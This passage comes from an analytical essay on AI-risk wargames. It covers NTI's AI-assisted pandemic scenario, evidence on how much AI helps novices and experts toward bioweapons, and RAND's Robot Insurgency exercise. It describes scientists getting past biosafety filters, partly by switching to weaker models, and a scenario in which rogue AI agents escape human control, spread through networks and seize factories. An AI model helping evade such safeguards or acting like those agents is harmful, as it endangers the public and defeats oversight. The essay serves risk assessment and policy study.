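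Buying twice as many ventilators would delay a shortage by only about a month, because that is how long the number of severe cases takes to double at the average pace.

The figures for the second move are harder to reconcile with the appendix. At most 36,000 people could have become severely ill by then, far fewer than the number of ventilators in the world. If everyone who sought treatment had received it, no more than about 5,300 people would have died, but the briefing gives 9,715 deaths. Ritterson and Cerles may have allowed for local shortages that don't show up in the regional totals. In the story, some countries have shortages as early as the first move.

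### The day the vaccine arrives

The designers stopped the simulation just as vaccination began, so the headline toll depends on the date they chose, when deaths were still rising. At the average rate of growth, if they had introduced the vaccine about a month earlier, the figures in the third briefing would have been around half as many cases and about 30 million deaths.

For the same reason, the number of daily vaccinations doesn't affect the 60 million, but it looks wrong. Severance and colleagues describe four million a day as close to the peak during COVID-19. Fry and Rapp (2021), in *46% of the world's population has received a COVID vaccine*, put the worldwide peak at 43.8 million shots a day, about 11 times as many. They used figures from Our World in Data, which Severance and colleagues also cite. Four million is closer to the US peak. According to *The Limitations of a Hypothetical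 All-Variant COVID-19 Vaccine*, Americans completed about 4.6 million vaccinations on 1 April 2021. Perhaps somebody mistook a national figure for a global one.

If the story continued, the death toll would depend heavily on the vaccination rate. At four million a day, vaccinating all 7.9 billion people would take more than five years, compared with six months at the real COVID-19 peak rate. Nearly nine in ten people have not yet caught the virus when the vaccine arrives, so the death toll could climb far above 60 million while they wait.

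If vaccination had instead begun on day 100, there would have been about 1.5 million cases by then, assuming cases doubled every 33 days from the second move onwards. Growth was probably faster than average in those early months, so a few million is more likely. Either figure is less than 1% of the infections in NTI's scenario.

An early start alone would not have been enough. Even with distancing in place, about 31% of the population, or 2.4 billion people, would have to be immune before the epidemic began to shrink. Immunizing that many people would take about 600 days at four million a day, and the virus would keep spreading for much of that time. At 43.8 million a day, it would take 55 days. These estimates are rough because they treat the world as a single population and ignore people who become immune by catching the virus, but the difference is large enough that the conclusion would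 hold even if both estimates were considerably off.

Studies of COVID-19 also found that the date and pace of vaccination both matter. In *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) fitted a compartmental model to deaths in 180 countries and territories, then reran the pandemic with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than it did. In the simulation, the earlier start averted an estimated 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021. The estimate rose to 11 million with more manufacturing and stronger health systems, and fell to 5.8 million if governments lifted restrictions sooner in response to the vaccine. In NTI's model, by contrast, populations keep distancing to the same degree whatever happens.

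Smaller changes also affect the death toll. According to *Impacts of a delayed and slow-paced vaccination on cases and deaths*, Rio de Janeiro could have avoided about 15,000 deaths by starting vaccination ten days earlier and vaccinating about 25% faster.

### Could a vaccine be ready in 100 days?

Barnsley and colleagues took their 100-day figure from the 100 Days Mission, a campaign that CEPI helps to lead. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* defines the goal as having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacturing, not as having vaccinated everyone. The first COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days, so NTI's figure of 400 days seems pessimistic.

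On 17 May 2026 the WHO declared an international emergency over Bundibugyo virus, a rare relative of the better-known Ebola virus that was spreading in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) reports that the Serum Institute of India produced doses for trials in two weeks once it had the essential materials. But on day 100 the two leading vaccine candidates were still in Phase 1 trials, small early studies of whether a vaccine is safe and provokes an immune response. Researchers had lost time moving samples across borders and negotiating the agreements to do so, and they initially lacked capacity for tests in animals.

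On 30 November, day 197, doctors gave the first doses in a trial of whether a vaccine designed for this virus prevents the disease. By then the DRC had more than 12,100 confirmed cases, nearly 6,000 deaths and no approved vaccine, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). The comparison with NTI's story is imperfect, because a virus filling hospitals in every rich country would attract far more money, and trials get results sooner when more people are catching the disease. Still, after this experience 400 days seems like a plausible bad outcome.

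The delays also affect how much AI could help. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine in 36 hours, so AI could save little time on design when scientists already know how to vaccinate against a virus. Most of the 326 days went on testing and production. AI might shorten some of that work, for example by helping researchers discard weak candidates before a trial, but people would still have to sign agreements to send blood samples abroad. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat tracks progress towards the target. Its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) calls AI a core tool for the mission but concludes that the target is "not yet achievable in many areas". The secretariat also notes that the United States, Britain, Germany and France all cut funding for international health and research in 2025.

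### What the players could change

The designers had fixed the cases and deaths for all three moves in advance, so nothing the 14 players in Munich said could change them. Distancing began on day 30 regardless of the players' views, and the vaccine arrived on day 400. The simulated death toll had already reached 60 million when the players received a list of options to judge.

The six options could not have changed the death toll even if the designers had fed the answers back into the model. All of them were ways to prevent the misuse of AI tools and would mostly take effect before an outbreak, but the model starts after the virus has reached countries around the world and has no input for how likely that was. Its inputs concern masks, hospital equipment and vaccines, which the players were not there to discuss.

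A supporter of the exercise could answer that the toll shows the value of prevention. If controls on AI tools reduced the chance of such a pandemic by one percentage point, they would save 600,000 lives on average. This is a fair use of the number, but it has two limits. The toll multiplies the benefit of every preventive measure equally, so it doesn't help in choosing between, for example, managed access and controls on training data. The benefit also shrinks as the response improves, and anyone who cites the 60 million in favour of controlling AI tools is assuming a 400-day wait for a vaccine. If vaccination began a month earlier, or if people distanced more strictly, the same controls might save half as many lives or fewer.

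Severance and colleagues make four recommendations, one of which is to use AI to detect outbreaks and develop vaccines faster. They suggest that quick countermeasures could also make biological weapons less attractive. Of the four recommendations, this is the one they could have tested most directly with the model, by running it again with an earlier vaccine, but they published results for only one set of inputs.

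A different design could have let players decide how strict social distancing should be or how much to spend on vaccine factories, with a new death toll calculated after each decision. A computer can solve equations like these in seconds. This design would have been closer to a wargame as the British handbook defines it, but would have left less time for discussing AI. A simpler alternative would have been to give the commission in the third move a sheet of paper with the death tolls for a vaccine on days 100, 250 and 400.

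## Whether AI helps attackers as much as the scenarios assume

NTI's pandemic scenario assumes that somebody made the virus with help from AI, and so do the other two. NTI's epidemic model cannot show whether anyone could have made it.

That premise combines four claims: AI lets novices do work that used to require training, AI makes trained groups more capable, design tools make worse pathogens possible, and laboratory work is no longer an obstacle. A reader can accept any of these and reject the others. Researchers have tested the claim about novices most thoroughly, perhaps because novices are easier to recruit than virologists.

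### Novices at a computer

Early studies suggested that language models gave attackers little extra help. In a 2024 RAND study, teams playing attackers planned a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet, and the researchers found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024) similarly concluded that publicly available language models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed. These findings are dated because they concern chatbots much weaker than the ones people use today.

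By 2025, the results on computer-based tasks looked very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests. Ten novices came from fields such as English and philosophy and alternated between working with and without language models. The other 47 had a technical background and could program, and each worked under only one condition. Novices with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, with a plausible range of 2.6 to 6.9 times.

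For four of the tests, Zhang and colleagues also had scores from experts who could use the internet but not AI. The novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four. The comparison somewhat favors the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not ask a colleague. The result is still striking because the novices had hardly ever done a biology experiment.

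The language models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. Some participants evidently rejected good answers or never asked the right question. The measured uplift could therefore grow as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

### Novices in a laboratory

Making a virus takes hands-on laboratory work, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps with that too in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models of the time, with safety filters switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

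Participants used a harmless virus to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions, and had to pick their own materials from a stock list. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the two funders. Hong and colleagues consulted both funders about the design but gave neither authority over it.

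The researchers chose completion of the three core tasks as their main measure before the trial began. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6%).

This result doesn't prove that AI makes no difference, because so few participants finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group to finish, while experts and experienced forecasters in a companion survey predicted 27% and 12%. The work was much harder than any of them expected. If AI had doubled a novice's odds of finishing, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

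Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the task of growing human cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The gap was larger and statistically significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and across four of the tasks a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the results, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it makes an enormous effect look unlikely.

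The two studies used overlapping sets of models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the difference between a fourfold gain on a computer and a small, uncertain gain in the laboratory is probably due more to the type of work than to the AI. The laboratory participants often received wrong answers about which sequences and materials to use, and had trouble getting accurate ones. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

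Five people completed the core tasks with only the internet to help them. Anyone estimating how many people could attempt something dangerous needs this baseline as much as the uplift, and one in 15 of all undergraduates would not be a negligible number. But those five were given a fully equipped laboratory and the materials. The researchers had also simplified some tasks and did not require anyone to combine them into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warn against concluding that their participants could have set up a working laboratory or carried out a whole project by themselves.

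They also warn against treating the result as a worst case. That warning matters more now, because the models in the trial are well over a year old and their successors are far more capable. A novice in 2026 might get correct answers to questions that the 2025 models got wrong. Only another laboratory trial could establish whether that novice would then carry out the work properly.

### What AI adds to expertise

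Evidence on trained people comes mostly from written tests, and much of it comes from the companies that build the models. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an evidence review by international experts, cites a test of practical problems in virology experiments on which language models outperformed 94% of the experts who took it. The models have improved since. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, lists the model's score on this test as 57.4% in April 2026, compared with 22.1% for experts.

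A high score means that the model would be a knowledgeable adviser, but measuring how much an expert gains from the advice requires comparing experts who have the model with experts who don't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a document published with the model to describe its abilities and risks, reports trials of this kind with PhD-level biologists. In the virology trial, average marks for the written plans ranged from 0.27 out of 1 in the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. The plans written with Mythos Preview still contained 4.3 critical failures on average, down from 6.6 with an earlier Claude model, and even the best plans in the trials were not fully workable.

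The trials went no further than written plans. A real project would run into obstacles that the plan didn't anticipate. But a trained biologist whose experiment fails has some chance of working out why and trying again, which a novice may not, so four serious errors in a first draft would not necessarily stop a patient team.

Anthropic uses two thresholds for biological and chemical risk. A model meets the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whom Anthropic regards as the main constraint on developing a new weapon. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 between the two, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It added that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)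 for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, puts that model in the same position "with some uncertainty".

OpenAI has a comparable category called High, for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first applied it to its ChatGPT agent in 2025, saying that this was a precaution and that it had no definitive evidence the agent could provide such help. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High, including the cheapest.

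These classifications can easily be mistaken for proof of danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes several developers as having added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out a danger, which is different from having demonstrated it. It also finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the overall risk. In more recent statements, Anthropic goes further and describes help that it believes its models can give. These are still a developer's judgements about its own products, made without waiting for a laboratory trial, though delaying safeguards until after a trial would have been less cautious.

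The judgements also describe models without safeguards, which most people can't use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model, released in November. Fable has strong biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations doing biomedical or cybersecurity research can apply for Mythos. Protection varies between companies. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's largest GPT-5.6 model refused 66% of high-risk biology requests before its release, while the best performers on that test refuse more than 90%. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, nine out of ten participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards of 2025.

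An exercise that gives its attackers "AI" without specifying the model and its restrictions therefore leaves out an important detail. A group limited to the public version of a leading model gets less help than one with an unrestricted version, or with a somewhat weaker model that it can download and run privately. None of the published accounts of the three exercises discusses this much, although whether safeguards would have made a difference depends heavily on it.

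### Five cases at Anthropic

Some evidence about trained scientists comes from real use of AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases of biological research on Claude, three involving viruses and two involving toxins, that could have helped develop weapons. In every case the users were working scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its service. Anthropic doesn't assert that any of them intended harm, and it withheld their names and institutions.

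Claude helped some of the scientists much more than others. Anthropic's filters blocked one request for help with a grant application, which proposed work at a military institute that could have made a virus more harmful. The research went ahead anyway, and Claude later helped edit some of its results. Another scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but could use only Anthropic's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject. Anthropic judged that help to be limited and mostly clerical. In a third case, a much stronger model drafted an entire grant application for a user in about an hour, from the central hypothesis to the statistics. The filters, which Anthropic had designed to keep novices away from known weapons, did little to block the two toxin projects.

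Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed the findings before publication, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. His description goes beyond Anthropic's own account. Volz's *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* quotes Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence: "What we don’t know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." Intent is hard to judge because a study of how a virus evades the immune system looks much the same whether its purpose is a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic also looked at 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of adversary states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

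The cases are good evidence that trained scientists, some of them with state support, want these models enough to go to some trouble for them. They are weaker evidence that the models made anything dangerous possible, because much of the recorded help was writing, planning and data analysis, which these scientists could presumably have done more slowly without the models. None of the five cases involves a terrorist group, which is mildly reassuring. But Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples and can see only what happens on its own service, so it would not detect a group running a downloaded model in private.

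### Whether design tools make worse pathogens possible

In RAND's scenario the virus is AI-generated, and in NTI's an extremist group called KILL-9 used biological design tools. Both scenarios assume that such tools can produce something that works and is worse than what attackers could have made without them, which is the claim with the least public evidence.

The number of tools is growing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that most are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. General-purpose models are also entering the field. According to *Section 2*, Mythos Preview outperformed at least three-quarters of a comparison group of American specialists at predicting what biological sequences do, in a task from the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics. But predicting the properties of a harmless molecule is a long way from designing a pathogen that survives, infects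 people and spreads.

Nobody can responsibly close that gap with a direct experiment, because it would require making a biological weapon. Researchers have to rely on harmless substitutes and expert judgement. In September, Anthropic judged that its best model still could not replace the experts needed for a new weapon. If that is right, a group without such experts could not yet do what KILL-9 does in the story. But KILL-9 has those experts, and the published tests give little idea of how much AI could help a group like that.

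### The argument over tacit knowledge

Specialists disagree in print, as the players did in Munich, about how much of the actual work of biology can be written down and how much depends on tacit knowledge.

Brent and McKelvey (2025), in the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, consider tacit knowledge a weak barrier. They examine the case of a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work and built a bomb, as well as past efforts to document how scientists produce viruses. From these examples they identify what makes a technical project succeed, and they argue that a language model can put those elements into words. They also questioned three models from 2024 about recovering a known virus from synthetic DNA and found the guidance accurate. They conclude that models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon,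 and that safety assessments that count on tacit knowledge create a false sense of security.

Ouagrham-Gormley (2026) takes nearly the opposite position in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She is a George Mason University researcher who studies biological weapons programmes, and her main evidence is historical. A Soviet institute in Russia designed a weapon and sent detailed instructions and samples to a factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The factory had professional staff and state backing, but it needed five years to produce the weapon. The staff could not fill the gaps in their knowledge until the original scientists came to work beside them, and adapting the process to local conditions took another three years.

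Ouagrham-Gormley distinguishes several kinds of tacit knowledge. Some belongs to an individual, who may not even be aware of having it. Some belongs to a team and disappears when the team breaks up, and some lies in how an organisation arranges its work, so no single person has all of it. Developing a weapon also involves many stages, each requiring different skills, and a failure at one stage can ruin the work done before it. She calls the problem of fitting these stages together integration, and she thinks that assessments of AI neglect it because they concentrate on the first stage, designing the agent.

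Her article does not name Brent and McKelvey, but it responds to the kind of argument they make. She objects to analysts who treat tacit knowledge as just laboratory tips that nobody has written down yet. She argues that a beginner cannot tell when an AI's instructions are wrong, and that even perfect instructions don't give someone the skill to carry them out or adapt them to a particular laboratory.

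Brent and McKelvey's bomber succeeded without a team of teachers like the one a Soviet institute sent to Stepnogorsk. Unlike the factory's staff, an attacker today can also ask a language model what has gone wrong in a particular room on a particular day. But one successful bomber tells us little without a count of the people who tried and failed, and his materials were not alive. The accuracy of the models' guidance also doesn't show that anybody could follow it.

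Ouagrham-Gormley's history also has limits, because the Soviet programme was meant to develop weapons that factories could produce in quantity for an army. A group that wanted to start a pandemic might settle for far less, so the five years at Stepnogorsk can't be used to estimate how long such a group would need.

The laboratory trial's results partly support both sides. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it. That counts against the idea that practical skill always requires an apprenticeship. One of the tasks most people failed depended heavily on choosing the right sequences and materials, which is explicit knowledge that later models may supply. On the other hand, the AI users often received wrong answers of the kind Ouagrham-Gormley describes.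 Hardly anyone in either group completed all the core tasks, even though the trial did not require most of the integration that she considers decisive.

Her view of the whole process seems better supported than her view of each skill involved. Novices can learn individual techniques faster than the older literature implied, but nobody has published a demonstration that AI can sustain a long, secret project. Automation could change this. According to the October 2025 update, AI has partly automated some laboratory work, which may spread skills that used to be scarce, although people are still essential for overseeing the work and carrying it out.

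The two sides also favour different defences. Brent and McKelvey want better tests of what models can teach, which developers could use to reduce the risk before release, and they accept that broader measures may be necessary. Ouagrham-Gormley would rather disrupt the people and projects through stronger export controls and on-site inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention. She notes that Iraq, the Soviet Union and Aum Shinrikyo all interrupted their work or moved equipment when they feared inspectors or the police. The options NTI gave its commission were much closer to Brent and McKelvey's approach, but some players moved towards hers by suggesting, unprompted, that governments watch supply chains and financial transactions.

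### Which evidence fits which scenario

None of the three exercises is about novices. The terrorists in the 2024 exercise recruited scientists, KILL-9 has its own virologists, and RAND's players faced states among the competitors for new weapons. The best-designed experiments on AI and biology test whether AI helps novices, a threat the exercise designers left out of their scenarios, though players in Munich discussed it. The trial by Hong and colleagues is therefore not a reason to dismiss KILL-9, and KILL-9 doesn't show that amateurs are about to make viruses.

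The trials with PhD-level biologists and Anthropic's opinion that an unrestricted model can significantly help well-resourced attackers both support the assumption that AI would improve the planning of a group like KILL-9. The story also requires the design tools to deliver a working pathogen, which no public evidence shows they can do, and the team to complete every stage of the work in secret. The history of real programmes suggests that the group would most likely fail at this last requirement. NTI's designers could reasonably make all these assumptions for the exercise, but a player asked how likely the story is would need to consider each one.

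RAND's scenario assumes less about its characters and more about the technology. An accident requires only a laboratory that already has the virus, not murderous intent or a plan of attack. The race between states is also easier to believe after Anthropic's disclosures, which show state-supported scientists going out of their way to use American models for sensitive work. Whether AI could have generated the virus is as uncertain as it is in NTI's story.

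RAND's players had to judge whether AI was a force multiplier or a game changer, and at the end of 2026 the published evidence favours "force multiplier". Trained people write better plans and finish paperwork faster with AI, while the one large laboratory trial found at most a modest benefit for beginners. But that trial used models from mid-2025, and whether AI is a game changer depends on current and future models. Officials would learn more about this question by repeating the trial with late-2026 models, and including some trained biologists, than by running another ten sessions of the exercise.

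## The Robot Insurgency exercise and what it assumes about robots

In the pandemic exercises, people release a virus that AI helped them make. RAND's Robot Insurgency has no human attacker, although the players don't learn this until halfway through. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, and Smith and colleagues describe these runs.

### The plot

The first briefing describes a massive cyberattack that has disrupted services across the United States and killed 26 people in Los Angeles. The targets are cyber-physical systems, which are machines and installations run by networked software: driverless cars, drones, robots, and the controls of water and power plants. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks in other countries. The government doesn't know who is responsible. The players, acting as the president's Principals Committee, discuss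 who might have done it, how to respond and how to prevent a repeat. Their options include military action against any state that seems to be involved, and shutting down digital systems.

A week later in the story, they meet again. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through digital systems worldwide and begun taking over factories. They are undermining economies, armed forces and society. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

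The attacker in the Robot Insurgency exercise is software that breaks into machines, including robots, rather than robots turning on their owners, as the title suggests. If the designers had removed every robot and car and left only the water and power plants, the players would still have had to work out who was responsible and whether to treat China as an enemy or a partner. They would have lost most of the discussion about which machines to switch off. That part of the results depends on the robots, while the rest depends on the software agents' ability to break in, survive and spread.

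Smith and colleagues wanted a single scenario to cover both a huge cyberattack carried out with AI and the loss of human control over a powerful AI system. They saw the two risks as related because a rogue AI agent would act through computer networks, at least at first. They emphasised loss of control because of how much damage it might do, though they concede that it is unclear what form it would take.

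### The players

The four groups differed a great deal.

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 | 14 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 | 11 |
| All | 17 | 33 | 50 |

Eleven of the 17 officials played in the fourth run, including three senior enough for RAND to call them principals. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues usually say whether a point came up in one, two or all four runs, but not which ones. So a point that came up in all four must have come up in the run with most of the officials, while a point from two runs might have come only from groups made up mostly of analysts.

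### Why the culprit mattered so much

The first briefing names no culprit, and every group discussed who it might be. The answer determined what players wanted to do about China.

If China had launched the attack, players regarded it as an act of war. They also feared that China might be about to move elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait, so they wanted a forceful response to pre-empt that. If terrorists were responsible, the United States would want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, it could spread through networks in any country, and the United States would quickly need China's help to lock those networks down.

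Players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. Ships and aircraft moving towards Taiwan would look to Beijing like preparations for war, and a government that expects war is unlikely to open its networks to American investigators. The players therefore had to choose. Mobilising against an innocent China would lose the president an essential partner and might start a war, while cooperating with a guilty China would reveal to the attacker which American networks were failing.

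This is the exercise's main result, and it came up in all four runs, so it wasn't only the analysts' view. Terrorists and a rogue AI agent both led players towards cooperation with China, so the incompatibility is only between those two cases and an attack by China. Investigators would most urgently need to establish whether China was responsible. If it wasn't, they could work out who was a little later.

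Real events might not fit these categories. China could have released the agents deliberately and then lost control of them, or they could have escaped from a laboratory by accident. They could also have come from an American company. China would then have good reason to blame the United States, and asking China for help would be awkward. The published plot does not say where the agents came from. Players evidently saw the problem, because they asked for ways to trace an AI agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

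The exercise probably made it easier to suspect a rogue AI than it would be in reality. RAND's players knew they were in an exercise about artificial general intelligence. Real officials hearing about a cyberattack on water plants would have no such hint, and might take much longer to consider that no human had ordered it. After a week, the designers also told the players with complete certainty that a rogue AI was responsible.

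The result also depends on RAND's instruction to assume that world politics is much as it is today. Rivals can sometimes talk while their forces are on alert, and the United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 for that purpose. A hotline would not be enough for a joint effort to lock down networks, but it could make the choice less stark than it was for these players. The incompatibility comes from the players' own judgement about how China would behave. That judgement is plausible, but the exercise could not test it because the second turn was scripted.

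Players used the term "no-regret responses" for measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening cyberdefences for military communications and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs could give players the means to attribute the attack quickly. If those players still disagreed about China, the cause would be something other than uncertainty about who was responsible.

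### Further attacks, the public and the AI's motives

Every group also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming. Players said this uncertainty would push them towards more aggressive responses and preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. This pressure to act quickly conflicts with what they had concluded about attribution, because doubt about the culprit is a reason to wait. A committee under both pressures could easily settle on the suspect it already had in mind. Smith and colleagues report the two concerns separately, but their combination may be the most dangerous problem the exercise revealed.

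Emergency measures could also do damage of their own, and players asked for estimates of how each one would affect the economy and daily life. They did not have these estimates, and a real committee presumably would not have them either.

In the first turn, two of the groups wanted to prevent a public panic that would interfere with their plans. By the second turn, they were considering what people might do on their own initiative. Some players thought the government might have to encourage civilians to destroy potentially dangerous machines, but others objected that this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached agreement. People can destroy such machines without official encouragement. Gioino (2026) includes a photograph of a driverless taxi burning in Los Angeles during a protest in June 2025.

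In the second turn, the players also had to guess what the AI agents wanted. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's motives and psychology, partly so that someone could communicate with it, but players in all four runs also wanted to attack it.

The designers kept the agents silent, so players had only the agents' behaviour as evidence of their aims. The agents might have taken over factories to make something, but they could equally have done it to damage an economy. If they had made a demand, even an impossible one, players could have discussed bargaining, stalling or deception. An AI trained on human language could presumably communicate if it had a reason to, so the designers did not have to make the agents silent, and a different choice might have produced a very different second hour.

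### How many robots there are

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025) explains why RAND researchers worry about robots. The paper appeared a month before the report on the exercise, and Vermeer and Smith worked on both.

Its argument starts from two trends: robots are becoming more common, and AI systems are getting better at planning and acting on their own. Robots run on software that an attacker may be able to reach. If many of them share a flaw, a hostile state, or even a rogue AGI, could conceivably use it to command them all, so a group of machines could be "one software update or hack away" from serving an attacker. In its worst example, a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach endangers a million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of American container shipping.

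Vermeer and colleagues think the benefits of robots will outweigh the risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce those risks if people applied them properly. They are most concerned about a future robot that moves around freely, has dexterous hands and carries enough computing power to run an AGI.

They also argue that robots will vastly outnumber the officials who are supposed to protect the public from them, based on a comparison of worldwide projections for vehicles, drones and mobile robots with the size of the US federal workforce, civilian and military. The comparison doesn't show much, because most of those robots will never be in the United States and a crop-spraying drone isn't equivalent to a soldier. The danger depends on how many machines an attacker could reach in one place and what those machines can do.

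Factories had 5 million robots in use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. China installed 59% of that year's new robots and the United States about 6%. Most factory robots are arms fixed in one place, so they can't leave the building, but they could be relevant to the second turn, when the agents take over factories.

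Household robots are even more numerous. LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which reprints a release from the same federation, reports consumer sales of almost 34.2 million robots in 2025. Most consumer robots do domestic chores, and Vermeer and colleagues note that a hacked robot vacuum cleaner could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid.

The word "insurgency" brings humanoid robots to mind, but they are still rare. The federation counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids sold in 2025, based on a sample of suppliers. Sales have since grown quickly. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026, as reported by 杨 (2026) in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*. Over 60% of those went to entertainment, research, teaching and training-data collection, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses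 and logistics.

Another firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000 in the same six months and put China's share of the market at 77.9%, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). That leaves about 5,500 for the rest of the world. IDC expects annual shipments to pass 750,000 in 2030. Investors seem less certain. Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that the American robot maker Boston Dynamics has shelved its plans for a stock listing. There are too few humanoids for an uprising in American streets to be plausible in the near future that the exercise covers, though that could change by 2030.

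Driverless cars fit the first turn much better, because they are heavy, fast and already among the public. Waymo, the largest American operator, had about 4,000 in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). It wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 (Stumpf, 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Bloomberg estimates that Los Angeles has more than 900 of them (cited in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). That is enough for a scenario in which 26 people die there, especially when water and power systems also fail. RAND's designers didn't need millions of robots for their first turn, and they were sensible not to set the death toll higher.

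### Whether one fault could affect many machines

A large fleet is more dangerous if all its members can fail together, and the year's best evidence that they can is an accidental outage in Wuhan. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped there at the same time. Gioino reports that some stalled on overpasses and elevated roads, and passengers were stuck for up to two hours. Police blamed a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). The outage injured nobody, although Caixin Global (2026) mentions minor collisions.

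The outage supports part of RAND's premise, because a single problem disabled many vehicles in one fleet. It gives much less support to the idea that an attacker could direct them. The cars stopped, which is roughly what a designer would want a malfunctioning car to do, and an attacker using them as weapons would have to keep them driving. The fault also may not have affected the whole fleet, since Baidu runs more than 1,000 driverless taxis in Wuhan.

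Humanoid robots could fail in the same way. The two largest makers, AgiBot and Unitree, accounted for about three-quarters of shipments in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint. If each company uses similar software across its products, a serious flaw in either company's software could affect a large share of the world's humanoids.

In the exercise, however, the attack hits cars, drones, robots, water plants and power plants at once. Different companies build these, often with different software, and the older ones have little in common with a new robot. A shared flaw could explain the loss of one fleet, but is unlikely to explain the loss of all of them. The attacker would need to find and use many different flaws at about the same time, so the scenario depends more on how good the AI agents are at breaking into networks than on how similar the machines are.

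### Chinese robots and the question of blame

The concentration of robot makers in China also complicates the players' main problem. Chinese firms made nearly all the humanoid robots shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Vermeer and colleagues worry that if Chinese firms supply America's robots, China could use them for spying or sabotage.

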